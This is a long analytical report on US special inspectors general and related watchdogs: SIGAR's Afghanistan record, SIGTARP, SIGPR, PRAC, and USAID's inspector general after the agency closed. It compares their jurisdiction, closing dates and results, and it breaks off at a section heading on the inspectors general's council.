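The agencies listened to SIGAR in the narrow sense that they carried out most of its recommendations: 1,085 of nearly 1,500, or 73%, by September 2025. USAID carried out 86%, the State Department 74% and the Pentagon, which had the most money, 59%. In 2020 SIGAR found that the Pentagon took 30 months on average to close a recommendation. The Pentagon had named a senior official to follow up the recommendations of its own inspector general and of GAO, as federal rules require, but it had named no one to follow up SIGAR's.

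That detail suggests a drawback of the independence that SIGAR's staff prized. Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* quotes Gene Aloise, SIGAR's last acting head, recommending the office's founding law as a model for future watchdogs because "we were not under another agency or department". But a department can also more easily give low priority to an office outside it. The evidence for this is thin, though. SIGAR was also outside USAID, which still carried out most of what SIGAR asked. Much of that work was tidying up contract costs, which is easier than reforming an army's payroll.

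The people spending the money responded more to their own incentives than to any audit. SIGAR's final report describes commanders whose superiors often judged them by how much they spent. In 2010 a US general in Helmand province asked the Pentagon not to build a $36 million command centre, because existing buildings would do. A more senior general refused, reasoning that it would not be "prudent" to cancel a project that Congress had already funded. Contractors had nearly finished the building by April 2013, months after the end of the troop surge it was meant to serve, and nobody ever used it.

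The larger reason is that an agency could accept every recommendation and still fail. Most of SIGAR's recommendations asked an agency to run a programme better by setting targets, keeping records, and checking that Afghans could maintain what it built. SIGAR's final report concludes that the problem was the attempt itself. It warns against assuming that "improvements in technique or tweaks in strategy" can rescue a mission with a flawed premise, and several of the former officials SIGAR interviewed thought the effort could never have succeeded. SIGAR tried to address this with "lessons learned" reports on whole fields such as policing and elections, beginning in 2016, but by then Congress had appropriated well over $100 billion.

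Congress was also the only reader of SIGAR's reports that could stop the money. It received them every quarter, heard SIGAR officials testify 24 times, and approved another $44 billion after 2014. When a committee took up a specific finding, as with the helicopters, the money stopped within months. Aloise told reporters that the quarterly reports had shown district after district falling to the Taliban and that "you could predict the future" from them, though that is easier to claim in hindsight. The final report was meant to assess what effect SIGAR had on the events that ended in August 2021, and two former members of Congress were interviewed for it about SIGAR's influence, but its chapter on the war's failure reaches no conclusion about that effect.

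### What its powers left out

SIGAR could subpoena contractors, but it couldn't make Afghan or American prosecutors take up its cases. Afghan officials who investigated powerful men too closely lost their posts. In 2013 the deputy US ambassador in Kabul told a Justice Department official, who was working with SIGAR, to drop the investigation of Mahmoud Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, over the theft of nearly $1 billion from the country's largest bank. In the United States, the Justice Department's fraud section took seven to nine years to decide whether to prosecute some cases. SIGAR hired its own prosecutors, which worked well at first, but later recruits had less experience.

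Barring contractors from future government work was a partial alternative to prosecution, since it needs no conviction. SIGAR could not do this itself either, so it referred 1,076 people and companies to the agencies that could, and had lawyers prepare complete files to help officials decide quickly. The agencies suspended 141 and debarred or otherwise excluded 582.

### A weak start and a fight over records

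SIGAR's first years were its worst, although its legal powers had not been cut. Its first head was Arnold Fields, a retired Marine general. In 2010 other inspectors general reviewed the office through their council, CIGIE, and found serious shortcomings in its audits and investigations. Senators of both parties called for Fields to go, and he resigned early in 2011. Acting heads ran the office until John Sopko, a former prosecutor and congressional investigator, took over in July 2012. The peer review served its purpose, and the office improved. It began financial audits in 2012, and its investigations staff grew to a peak of 61 in 2014.

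SIGAR had a discredited or temporary leader for most of fiscal years 2009 to 2012, when Congress appropriated $58 billion for Afghanistan, nearly 40% of the total. Senate confirmation might have exposed a poor choice of leader sooner, but it would also have delayed an office that was already starting six years into the spending.

After the Taliban took Kabul, the United States kept paying for food, health care and other aid. Officials at the State Department and USAID argued that this was humanitarian and development assistance, not reconstruction, and so lay outside SIGAR's jurisdiction. In 2022 SIGAR complained to Congress that the two agencies were withholding information. Aloise later told The Washington Times (2026) that the Biden administration had instructed its people not to work with SIGAR's, and that it took "a bipartisan effort in Congress" to get the work going again. He said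 the Obama and first Trump administrations had mostly supported the office.

This account comes from one side. The wording of the 2008 law favoured SIGAR because it plainly covered "products or services" for Afghans, though the agencies' argument had some basis, since few people would call a food parcel reconstruction. SIGAR still did not get the records. It had no subpoena power over agencies, so it could only complain to Congress and wait.

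In August 2023 SIGAR reported that USAID had visited only 268 of more than 3,000 sites handing out emergency food. In January 2024 it found that a USAID bureau had paid nearly $40 million to aid groups without the required checks for links to terrorism. Two of the five State Department bureaus it examined that July could not show they had done their own checks.

Officials could also limit what SIGAR told the public. In early 2015, SIGAR had to leave information about the Afghan forces out of its 26th quarterly report because the military had newly classified it. *Darkness Falls on Afghanistan Oversight*, an analysis by the Project on Government Oversight, called this "pointless government censorship".

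### The closing date and what SIGAR left behind

The 2008 law had tied SIGAR's end to the amount of unspent money, as it did for SIGIR. In December 2024, while American aid was still flowing to Afghanistan, Congress replaced that rule with a fixed closing date of January 31, 2026, in section 7809 of the defence law for fiscal 2025. A few weeks later President Trump removed Sopko and other inspectors general, and Aloise, the deputy since 2012, led the office through its last year. In 2025 the administration also cancelled every aid award inside the country. This left little new spending to audit by the closing date, which Congress could not have known when it set the date.

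The fixed date gave SIGAR 13 months to wind up, and it had begun work on the final audit a year before the law passed. It handed over only five open recommendations, all from financial audits, to the inspectors general of the agencies concerned. The number was low partly because, when an agency had not acted on a recommendation after two years, SIGAR gave it 90 days' notice and then closed the item as not implemented. Figures for the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID imply that it closed about 390 this way, and no successor has a duty to pursue them.

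The Pentagon's misstated accounts are the largest unresolved issue. More than two years after its inspector general asked for corrected figures, the Pentagon had neither produced them nor answered SIGAR's repeated questions. SIGAR suggested that Congress might take up the matter. SIGAR also stopped reporting on the $3.5 billion of frozen Afghan central bank money that the United States had moved to a fund in Switzerland. The fund had paid out nothing for the benefit of Afghans.

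Some oversight continues. On February 24, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general issued *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan (OES)*, a report covering the work of the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID. USAID had closed by then, but its inspector general was still overseeing it. Each office again oversees its own department's spending, the arrangement Congress created SIGAR to get beyond.

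SIGAR's website went offline before the office closed. Staff had sent a final copy of the site, with all the public reports, to the CyberCemetery, an archive of defunct government websites at the University of North Texas. They expected it to appear there soon after the live site shut down, but it still had not on January 28, three days before the closing date. "SIGAR does not know why," the office told The Washington Times. The UNT Digital Library now lists the site in that collection, and the Modern War Institute at West Point has posted the final report and interviews from SIGAR's oral history project. The final report's reading list still directs readers to the old website, which no longer works.

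## Bank rescue and pandemic relief: how scope and closing dates shaped three watchdogs

In October 2008, eight months after creating SIGAR, Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and created a special inspector general for it (SIGTARP) in the same law. In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth over $2 trillion. It created the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery (SIGPR) to examine Treasury lending, and the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of serving inspectors general within CIGIE, to oversee the relief as a whole.

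SIGTARP and SIGPR had nearly the same legal powers, but SIGTARP lasted 15 years and SIGPR five. They differed in the money they could examine and in the rule that set when they closed.

| | SIGTARP | SIGPR | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $50 million | $25 million | $80 million |
| Jurisdiction | Almost any action under the bank rescue law | Treasury loans and investments under one subtitle of the CARES Act | Pandemic relief spending, and since July 2025 programmes funded by that year's tax and spending law |
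| Closing rule | When the government has sold its last TARP asset and its last TARP insurance contract has expired | Five years after the CARES Act | Fixed date |
| Closing date | First half of 2024 | March 27, 2025 | September 30, 2025, later moved to September 30, 2034 |
| Convictions | 364 by April 2019 | 32 guilty pleas | Partner offices count them |
| Recoveries | $11.4 billion | $196.5 million in "financial benefits" | $261.9 million from one data model |
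| Cost | About $320 million for 2010 to 2019 | $62.3 million | At least $168 million appropriated |

SIGTARP's recoveries are by far the largest and should be discounted the most. Its last quarterly report, *Letter from the Special Inspector General*, lists 476 defendants, of whom 328 went to prison, including 75 bankers. The Justice Department and other authorities prosecuted those cases. SIGTARP's investigations also led to enforcement actions against 25 companies, including some of the country's largest financial institutions. The letter does not separate SIGTARP's contribution from anyone else's. SIGTARP's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2019) put recoveries at $10 billion, or 31 times its budget, which implies the cost of about $320 million shown in the table. If SIGTARP deserved only a tenth of the credit, it would still have brought in about $3 for every dollar it cost.

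### The Treasury's claim to supervise SIGTARP

Neil Barofsky, who became head of SIGTARP in December 2008, was the first special inspector general nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP)* (2009), the rescue law did not place the office under any agency head's supervision, but its wording was ambiguous in several places.

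Barofsky first ran into trouble with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In January 2009 he planned to send letters asking every company that had received TARP money how it had used the funds. OMB objected that the letters were subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts how federal agencies collect information from the public. Senator Charles Grassley said that OMB gave emergency approval, withdrew it within minutes, and then asked for 15 days of public comment. OMB relented in early February, and the resulting audit covered more than 360 banks.

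In April 2009 Congress widened SIGTARP's authority to almost any action under the rescue law. It also required the Treasury secretary to fix the problems SIGTARP found or certify to Congress that no action was needed. The Treasury had seven days to make the $50 million available. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may have set this deadline because SIGAR had not received $20 million in authorised start-up money.

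The dispute over supervision began at about the same time, during an audit of bonuses at AIG, an insurer that the government had rescued. The Treasury withheld documents from the auditors, citing attorney-client privilege. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the refusal came in late March or early April, and officials worried that giving the documents to SIGTARP would waive the privilege. Sharing a privileged document with an outsider can waive it, so it mattered whether SIGTARP was part of the Treasury. But if it was, the secretary might claim the "general supervision" that agency heads have over permanent inspectors general.

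The law firm Willkie's *TARP Enforcement* (2009) reports that the Treasury later handed over the documents. The Treasury still asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, whether the secretary supervised SIGTARP. Grassley wrote to the secretary on June 17 to ask why the Treasury had sought the opinion, and called the privilege claim "specious". In August George Madison, the nominee for Treasury general counsel, accepted that SIGTARP was part of the department, that giving it documents did not waive privilege, and that the secretary could not halt its audits. But he would not withdraw the request for an opinion, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Questions and answers between Sen. Grassley and George Madison* (2009).

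The Treasury withdrew its challenge to SIGTARP's authority at the start of September without explanation, as the Project on Government Oversight reported in *Treasury Stands Down from Attempt to Challenge SIGTARP's Authority*. Barofsky took this as an acknowledgement that the secretary did not supervise the office. The withdrawal left SIGTARP free to work, but nobody had ruled on the question, so a later secretary could in principle have raised it again.

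### What "this Act" meant for SIGPR

SIGPR also had a dispute with the Treasury, and this time the Office of Legal Counsel ruled on it. The CARES Act let SIGPR examine loans and investments that the Treasury made "under this Act", and the Treasury's management of any programme "established under this Act". It did not specify which act, and some subtitles of Division A, the larger of the CARES Act's two divisions, are acts with their own names. SIGPR's section was in one of these, the Coronavirus Economic Stabilization Act, which set up a $500 billion fund for lending to businesses.

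If "this Act" meant all of Division A, SIGPR could examine two other Treasury programmes: the Coronavirus Relief Fund, which paid state and local governments, and the Payroll Support Program, which paid airline workers' wages. Brian Miller, the head of SIGPR, read it that way. *Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery*, an early summary by the Congressional Research Service, gave the same reading. The Treasury's permanent inspector general disagreed, and in December 2020 turned down Miller's proposal for a joint evaluation of the relief fund and asked the Treasury's lawyers to rule that SIGPR had no jurisdiction over either programme.

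Miller objected that the Treasury should not decide who could audit it, and took the question to the Office of Legal Counsel in January 2021. Later that month the Treasury's lawyers refused SIGPR direct access to the payroll programme's database. Miller described these events in SIGPR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2021).

The Office of Legal Counsel answered on April 29 in *Authority of the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery to Oversee Programs* (2021). Miller had relied mainly on section 3 of the CARES Act, under which a mention of "this Act" inside a division "shall be treated as referring only to the provisions of that division". He took this to mean the whole division. The Office read "only" as an upper limit, so "this Act" could also refer to just part of a division. It compared this to a rule that "Kansas City area" refers only to places in Kansas,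 which would exclude the Missouri suburbs but would not make all of Kansas part of the area.

That left the office to decide how much of Division A the phrase covered, and it concluded that it covered only the subtitle, for several reasons. The subtitle had its own name as an act, and its money paid for SIGPR. The words "loans, loan guarantees, and other investments", which define SIGPR's work, recur throughout the subtitle and appear nowhere else in Division A. Senate Democrats had also demanded a watchdog because they distrusted the $500 billion fund.

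The best argument for Miller's position was that other sections of the subtitle use the phrase "this subtitle" to refer to all of it, including one that creates a congressional commission to oversee the same lending. The Office of Legal Counsel called the question "close" and granted that this argument had "some force", but it would not give much weight to small differences of wording in a law "put together in a few days during an emergency".

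Congress could have settled the scope of SIGPR's mandate with a short amendment. PRAC's section had a similar flaw. It sat in Division B, so its reference to "this Act" left out everything in Division A. Congress corrected that in December 2020 by naming both divisions. Miller asked for a wider mandate for SIGPR in the April 2021 report, but Congress did not grant it.

### Full powers over a small portfolio

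The opinion took away none of SIGPR's formal powers. But in December 2020 Congress had also cancelled most of the $500 billion fund. According to the Treasury Department, that left SIGPR to oversee 35 direct loans worth $2.7 billion, mainly to airlines and defence businesses, and 1,830 loans worth $17.5 billion under the Main Street Lending Program, which the Federal Reserve ran with Treasury backing. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that SIGPR ended several audits and investigations and passed its material on the Coronavirus Relief Fund to the Treasury's inspector general.

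Miller called the result "permanently reduced oversight". Michael Horowitz, the chair of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, replied that the Treasury's inspector general was already overseeing both programmes and would continue to. His reply is a good answer to the fear that nobody was watching the money, but the programmes did lose a second auditor.

The damage to SIGPR was greater. It could not hire its first special agent until late December 2020, six months after Miller's appointment, because, it said, the Treasury had raised obstacles over its hiring authority. Four months later it had to close or transfer some of the cases it had just begun.

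PRAC partly remedied this by lending SIGPR its own wider authority under a written agreement. Five SIGPR agents worked part-time on PRAC's fraud task force, where they could investigate small-business grants and loans and unemployment benefits. SIGPR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2025) describes four cases from the last three months of 2024, none of which concerned the loans that the opinion had left to SIGPR. In the largest, a telecommunications company and its chief executive pleaded guilty to taking more than $127 million from a phone subsidy for poor households and from a small-business relief programme.

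In those three months, courts ordered $109.7 million of the $138.7 million in restitution ordered in SIGPR's cases since the office opened. SIGPR claimed that its investigations had returned three times its cost. Much of that return seems to have come from borrowed jurisdiction.

### PRAC's shared data centre

PRAC had ten inspectors general as members and put much of its effort into data analysis that other offices could use. Its Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence combines data and builds models that flag suspicious payments. The inspector general responsible for the programme then investigates, and any recoveries come from that office's cases.

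The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Report to Congress* (2025) describes two cases its data scientists worked on. They built a risk model for the inspector general of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer of private pensions, and by September 2025 the model had led to $261.9 million in civil and administrative recoveries. They also helped investigate Blueacorn, a company that processed small-business relief applications for lenders, by using network analysis to look for hidden links between people and applications. Prosecutors charged Blueacorn's founders with fabricating documents and taking kickbacks from borrowers.

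PRAC also created the fraud task force that SIGPR's agents joined. By early 2025 the task force had agents from 16 inspectors general's offices, and membership authorised them to investigate pandemic fraud outside their own agencies' programmes.

A small office could not afford to build such tools, and PRAC can keep using them on new programmes. But PRAC cannot do much if its partners lack agents to follow up the leads. Its results are also hard to measure, because a partner may count the same recovery. SIGPR's totals, for example, included cases from the task force. Global Government Forum's *US pandemic accountability committee gets funding to continue work to 2034* reports PRAC's estimate that the government could have saved almost $80 billion by using data analysis to prevent pandemic fraud. PRAC has an interest in that estimate because it provides such tools, but checking applications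 before payment would plausibly have saved more than trying to recover the money afterwards.

PRAC was due to close on September 30, 2025. In July, Congress used the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law, to extend PRAC until September 30, 2034 and give it $88 million. Route Fifty's *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'* (2025) describes the provision as having "snuck into law". Congress also extended PRAC's jurisdiction to the programmes that the new law funded. Despite the extension and funding, OMB withheld money from PRAC in 2026.

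### Whether fixed end dates weaken a watchdog

SIGPR is the best evidence that closing dates matter. It closed five years after the CARES Act. The Main Street loans also ran for five years, but lenders made them later, so they came due between July 2025 and January 2026, with 70% of the principal payable at the end. Defaults were most likely to reveal fraud when these large final payments came due, but SIGPR closed about four months before the first of them.

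The office began to shrink long before that. Miller told The Washington Times (2023) in November 2023, 16 months before the end date, that good staff were already leaving. SIGPR had 51 employees in July 2023 and 34 in May 2024, according to the news article *Full steam ahead*, and 21 by January 2025. Federal personnel rules also forced it to cut auditors and administrators in advance, according to its *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2024).

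About 40 cases were open when SIGPR closed. It referred some to other agencies, mainly the Justice Department, and dropped others, a former SIGPR official said in Government Executive's *End of pandemic inspector general's office could hurt ongoing efforts* (2025). Before closing, SIGPR had estimated that its investigations involved $577 million in potential fraud and as many as 130 possible defendants. SIGPR gave those figures while asking for more time, and some of the cases would surely have come to nothing. But Miller's warning that new agents would have to start almost from scratch seems plausible.

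GAO found that about 70% of the borrowers whose loans were still outstanding at maturity missed the final payment, which left nearly $2 billion at risk, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Pandemic-Era Loans Face Another $2 Billion Loss*. A missed payment is not fraud, and GAO linked the defaults to high interest rates. The Treasury's inspector general can still investigate these loans but does not have the staff who spent four years on them.

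SIGPR kept finishing cases as its end date approached. Of the 30 guilty pleas it had recorded by the end of 2024, 12 came in the last three months of that year. The end date did more harm to new work. In the same three months, SIGPR opened three investigations and no preliminary inquiries.

SIGTARP had no fixed closing date. Its last Senate-confirmed head, Christy Goldsmith Romero, told Federal News Network that "Congress learned its lesson" from earlier special inspectors general and tied the office to the life of the programme. Under SIGPR's rule, SIGTARP would have closed in October 2013, more than nine years before its main housing programme ended in April 2023. SIGTARP's investigators moved from bankers to swindlers who preyed on homeowners seeking help, and 121 of those swindlers had been convicted by the end.

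The returns did fall. Prosecutors had charged 427 people by April 2019, about 40 a year, but only 49 more by the end of 2023, about 10 a year. The last quarterly report includes a demolition contractor accused of overbilling Detroit for contaminated dirt and a man who had to repay $16,920 in housing aid. State prosecutors or a permanent inspector general could handle cases of that size. Recoveries still rose by about $1.4 billion over the same period, and the Treasury Department's *Special Inspector General for TARP* shows that leftover funds were enough to pay for the office's final year.

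A fixed closing date makes Congress reconsider whether an office still has enough to do, but the office closes by default if Congress does nothing. Senator Joni Ernst backed two bills to give SIGPR another five years. One received no action and the other left committee without reaching a floor vote, so the full Senate never decided whether to keep the office. PRAC's extension passed as part of a law that Congress was going to enact anyway.

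Fraud cases also take longer than five years. In 2022 Congress extended the time limit for prosecuting fraud in the main small-business relief programmes to ten years, so prosecutors can bring cases over fraud committed in 2020 until 2030. The Service to America Medals, an awards programme for civil servants, credits a team at the Small Business Administration's inspector general with returning about $1.2 billion in stolen relief money and says more will follow. That office is permanent, so its agents can stay with a case until it ends.

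Congress could have tied SIGPR's closing date to when the loans came due instead of when the law was enacted. If the office had closed two years after the last Main Street loan came due, it would have stayed open until January 2028. At its average cost of about $12.5 million a year, the extra time would have cost some $35 million, less than 2% of the nearly $2 billion at risk. Whether the extension would have paid for itself depends on how much of that was fraud.

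## USAID: an inspector general whose agency was closed

The office of inspector general at the US Agency for International Development (USAID OIG), the government's main foreign aid agency, has no set end date. Congress created the office in 1980 and brought it under the Inspector General Act in 1981. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down most of what the office existed to audit, but the office's statute did not change.

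### How the agency closed

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a pause and review of foreign aid. On February 3, the secretary of state told Congress that the State Department was reviewing USAID and might reorganise it, according to the department's Office of Inspector General (State OIG). The administration said it would put about 90% of USAID's workers on leave. A federal judge blocked the plan, but guards still turned away employees who came to headquarters on February 10, Defense One (2025) reported.

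USAID OIG wrote in an advisory notice published the same day that the agency's controls over humanitarian aid, which already had known shortcomings, were "now largely nonoperational". That left little way to track some $8.2 billion that USAID had committed to humanitarian work but not yet paid out. Trump dismissed the inspector general, Paul Martin, the next day.

Congress again received neither the 30 days' notice nor the reasons that the law requires. The Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described the dismissal as apparent retaliation for the inspector general's critical report. The timing supports this view, because Trump had removed 18 other inspectors general together in January but dismissed this one alone, a day after the report. Timing is the main evidence, though, since the president gave no reason.

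By March, USAID had cancelled $76.5 billion of its $159 billion in awards. On March 28 the State Department told Congress that it would take over some of USAID's functions by July 1 and end the rest. USAID laid off nearly 4,000 American staff, as well as its local employees abroad, who had numbered more than 5,200. State's inspector general found that the department was absorbing the work without a strategic workforce plan, according to Defense One's *Ready, slash, aim* (2025). USAID's overseas missions closed on August 15.

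Congress never abolished the agency. USAID OIG (2026) notes that USAID "continues to exist as a statutory entity", although it has effectively stopped operating independently.

### Powers that survived and powers that became hard to use

The office kept its right to see records, its power to subpoena contractors, its criminal investigators and its hotline. The 1980 law also has a clause that few other inspectors general have, which covers USAID and "any successor agency" that takes over the main responsibility for aid under part 1 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Toayoa Aldridge (2025), as acting head of the office, cited this clause in *Written Statement for U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations* to show that the office's mandate continued.

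The clause had a weakness because USAID still existed on paper, so an official could have refused the office access by arguing that USAID had no successor yet. In May 2025, USAID OIG (2025) wrote to two members of Congress that its staff "must be granted access" to the State Department's records and personnel, which suggests that access was not yet secure. Congress removed much of the doubt in its spending law for fiscal 2026, which affirmed the office's jurisdiction over programmes run by whichever agency is mainly responsible for that part of the Foreign Assistance Act.

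Other powers depended on someone at USAID responding. In May 2025 the agency had 320 open recommendations. Over $54 million in questioned costs was waiting for a USAID contracting officer to decide whether to recover it. USAID OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, shows that an accounting firm could give no opinion on USAID's fiscal 2025 accounts because the agency had not kept adequate records. The audit produced 20 recommendations, and the office treated all of them as closed because the agency was winding down. Eight lesser weaknesses found in the audit had also appeared in the previous year's audit.

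The right to see records is also of little use if nobody can open them. USAID OIG audits the U.S. African Development Foundation, a small grant-making agency, and could not give an opinion on its accounts either, because the foundation's staff were on leave without access to its main financial systems. In its *Operation Enduring Sentinel Lead Inspector General Quarterly Report to Congress*, which covers Afghanistan in the second half of 2025, USAID OIG reported that staff cuts at USAID had limited what it could find out. The State Department had hired no former USAID staff to run the Afghan programmes it inherited.

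In early 2025, the USAID office that decided whether to bar people and companies from government contracts and grants lost staff, and investigators lost, for a time, a way to keep wrongdoers out of aid work. USAID OIG had found evidence linking employees of UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, to Hamas. It referred them to the State Department's inspector general instead of that office, and by May the State Department had not acted. Investigators later regained this option. USAID barred a subcontractor's former employee in August 2025, and the first bar from the UNRWA investigation followed by March 2026.

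### One food grant, before and after

Before 2025, USAID's rulebook set detailed terms for its grants to charities and UN agencies. Charities had to disclose dealings with terrorist groups, and recipients had to report suspected fraud directly to the inspector general, though UN agencies often did not. Between October 2019 and June 2024, the World Food Programme reported 29 cases of possible misconduct to the inspector general and 519 to USAID itself. The inspector general therefore depended on USAID's staff to pass cases on, and those staff have gone. The State Department had much leaner rules, and in May 2025 it did not require UN agencies to report misconduct directly to the inspector general.

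The next task was to check whether the food arrived. Where American officials could not travel, USAID hired monitoring firms to visit the sites, and an auditor could compare their reports with the charity's. USAID cancelled many, perhaps all, of those contracts in 2025. USAID OIG had repeatedly criticised the monitoring for late reports and problems that nobody followed up, but without it an auditor in Washington would have had little except the charity's own account.

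An outside accounting firm then audited the recipient's books, USAID OIG checked the firm's report, and a contracting officer decided whether to demand money back. When the missions closed, more than 350 planned audits of this kind, covering about $1.2 billion, were outstanding.

The likely loss can be estimated roughly from past audits. USAID OIG's *Non-Federal Audits Helped Identify Millions in Questioned Costs to U.S. Foreign Assistance* reports that between October 2023 and March 2026 such firms audited nearly $3 billion and questioned over $50 million, or about 1.7%. At that rate the outstanding audits would question about $20 million. Agencies would recover little more than $1 million of that if they recovered the same share as they did from SIGAR's financial audits, about 6%. The loss of deterrence probably matters more, because recipients can no longer expect to be checked routinely.

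An audit of USAID's warehouse in Dubai, published in March 2026, is an example of earlier work completed under the new arrangements. The warehouse held about $10.3 million of food and other supplies in September 2024. Auditors found a $4 million discrepancy in the recorded value of the stock and found that USAID had not enforced parts of its contract for outside inspections. They addressed their recommendations to "responsible U.S. government officials", without naming an agency.

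The office is now inspecting food warehouses in Djibouti, South Africa and Texas that USAID used to run, to find out what condition the food is in and what officials plan to do with it. These inspections are worthwhile, but they are much narrower than an assessment of whether hungry people were fed.

### Staff, money and output

The office had staff at 12 overseas posts before the closure, according to USAID OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which covers October 2024 to March 2025. By September 2025 it had five overseas offices, in Pretoria, Bangkok, Tel Aviv, Kyiv and San Salvador. Aldridge put its budget at less than a quarter of 1% of foreign aid spending. USAID's programmes came to roughly $32 billion in fiscal 2024, so the office probably cost around $80 million a year.

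The office's output can be compared across the two half-years after the closure began. USAID OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) gives the figures for the first, April to September 2025.

| | April to September 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, evaluations and similar reports | 24 | 22 |
| Money those reports covered | $1.3 billion | $25.9 billion |
| Outside audits reviewed | 190 | 64 |
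| Money the outside audits covered | $7.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Investigations opened | 13 | 5 |
| Investigations closed | 63 | 11 |
| Referrals to prosecutors | 54 | 18 |
| Convictions | 10 | 5 |

The number of reports hardly changed, so it is a poor guide to what happened. Of the 22 in the second period, ten were annual reports on accounts and information security that the law requires, and three summarised outside audits. Three more examined the disposal of equipment from cancelled awards in Thailand, the Philippines and El Salvador, and found the process mostly orderly, which counts against the idea that the whole closure was chaotic. Only three examined how USAID had overseen aid to people in need. The jump in money covered is also misleading, because nearly all of the $25.9 billion comes from a single audit of budget support for Ukraine.

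Work that relied on the agency or its partners fell much further. The office reviewed 221 outside audits in the six months to March 2025, and less than a third as many in the same period a year later. Some of the drop came from having fewer awards to audit, and a government shutdown took up the first six weeks of the later period. Convictions are not yet a good measure of the closure's effect, because they come from cases that investigators opened years earlier. The fall in new investigations is a better warning sign, although the numbers are small.

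The office has also advertised a growing caseload, from 210 "matters" in May 2025 to 350 by the end of that year. But it opened only 13 investigations between April and September and closed 63, so it very likely counted the 210 and the 350 differently.

### A plan that depends on another department

The office's position improved somewhat in 2026. Congress funded it for the year and asked for a two-year programme of work. USAID OIG's *Oversight Plan FY 2026–FY 2027* (2026) lists 32 projects under way and 51 planned. Of these, 28 concern aid programmes, 20 concern USAID's remaining operations and its closure, and 35 concern three smaller aid agencies. The aid programmes include food aid in Sudan, $500 million of aid through the World Food Programme in Asia, and a $900 million portfolio of HIV-prevention work now at the State Department.

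Only seven of those 28 projects had started when the office published the plan. Most of the others require records and interviews from State, so the plan is better evidence of the office's intentions than of its ability to carry them out. Another project, already under way, tests whether USAID gave State the essential information about the awards it handed over. In March 2026 the office told a House subcommittee that it still had difficulty with staffing and access to information.

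In a May 2026 newsletter, USAID OIG announced that it was hiring criminal investigators and would recruit auditors and analysts next. It also planned an office in Nairobi. At the time of its latest half-yearly report, its leader was Van Nguyen, an acting deputy performing the inspector general's duties.

In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the exact position and role of USAID's Office of Inspector General as "uncertain" until Congress decides how to run foreign aid, but noted that Congress had continued to fund the office and had restated its jurisdiction. The office was still working late in 2026, although USAID had closed. According to its website, it began reviewing the lessons of USAID's monitoring contracts in June and auditing a $30 million award to the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation in July. On November 9 it announced the sentencing of a former USAID employee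 for pandemic relief fraud.

### Whether to merge it into the State Department's office

The best reason to fold USAID OIG into State OIG is access. The programmes, the records and the officials who can act on a recommendation are now at the State Department, where State OIG has a clear right to examine them. State OIG (2025) said it was ready to oversee the transferred aid and help finish USAID OIG's remaining investigations. Its *FY 2026 Work Plan* (2025) noted the change in the number and scale of aid programmes it had to cover, and Devex's *State Department watchdog office expands foreign aid investigations* reported that State OIG would start 25 new projects on aid.

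Keeping both offices also risks duplication. In July 2026 State OIG published its *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs*, on programmes transferred from USAID, while USAID OIG was examining the transfer from USAID's side. The two studies cover different questions, but the same officials may have to answer to both offices. Aid workers who suspect fraud also have two hotlines, and USAID OIG warned in 2025 that the transfer could leave them unsure which one to call.

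USAID OIG argues against a merger on the grounds that it is the only federal inspector general devoted entirely to foreign aid, and that this work needs staff stationed abroad. It has agreements with Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau and police, among others, that a new office could not replace quickly. Cooperation can take a long time to arrange. When the OIG asked four UN agencies for information, the fastest took six months, and OIG investigators had to sign an agreement and travel to Geneva before they could read the report.

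State OIG, by contrast, also inspects the department itself and the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the government's international broadcaster. Aid could become a lower priority in a year when an embassy scandal took up its staff. A merger would also make it unclear who audits the three smaller aid agencies.

Both offices have an interest in the answer, since the winner keeps the money and the staff. If aid stays at the State Department, the case for a merger based on access to records should prevail in the long run, because an auditor who has to ask another department for records will always be in a weak position. The arguments against a merger are about how to carry one out. USAID OIG came close to saying so in its letter of May 2025, which asked Congress to preserve the office's specialist focus in any merger and pointed out that a merger would need legislation. Congress passed such a law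 in 1996, when it merged the inspector general's office of the United States Information Agency into State's.

Congress did something similar more recently for the postal system. The Postal Service Reform Act of 2022 abolished the inspector general's office at the Postal Regulatory Commission, which regulates the Postal Service, and gave its work to the Postal Service's own inspector general. It is odd for one official to audit both the regulator and the body it regulates. But that official is one of the few inspectors general whom the law protects from removal without cause, and the statute provides that the Postal Service's inspector general "shall function as" the commission's as well. Members of Congress could debate the change before it happened, and it was clear afterwards who was responsible for auditing the commission.

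USAID's programmes have moved, but Congress has yet to decide which office should audit them in the long term. A merger law would have to transfer the open investigations, overseas posts and budget together, and name an auditor for the three smaller agencies. It would also have to make someone at the State Department responsible for the recommendations that USAID left unresolved.

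## The inspectors general's council: money withheld and a plan to move it

In the autumn of 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) shut down the inspectors general's council (CIGIE) without a change in the law. The council began the fiscal year on October 1 with $27.6 million in its account but could not spend any of it for 48 days. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council.

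### What the council does and who pays for it

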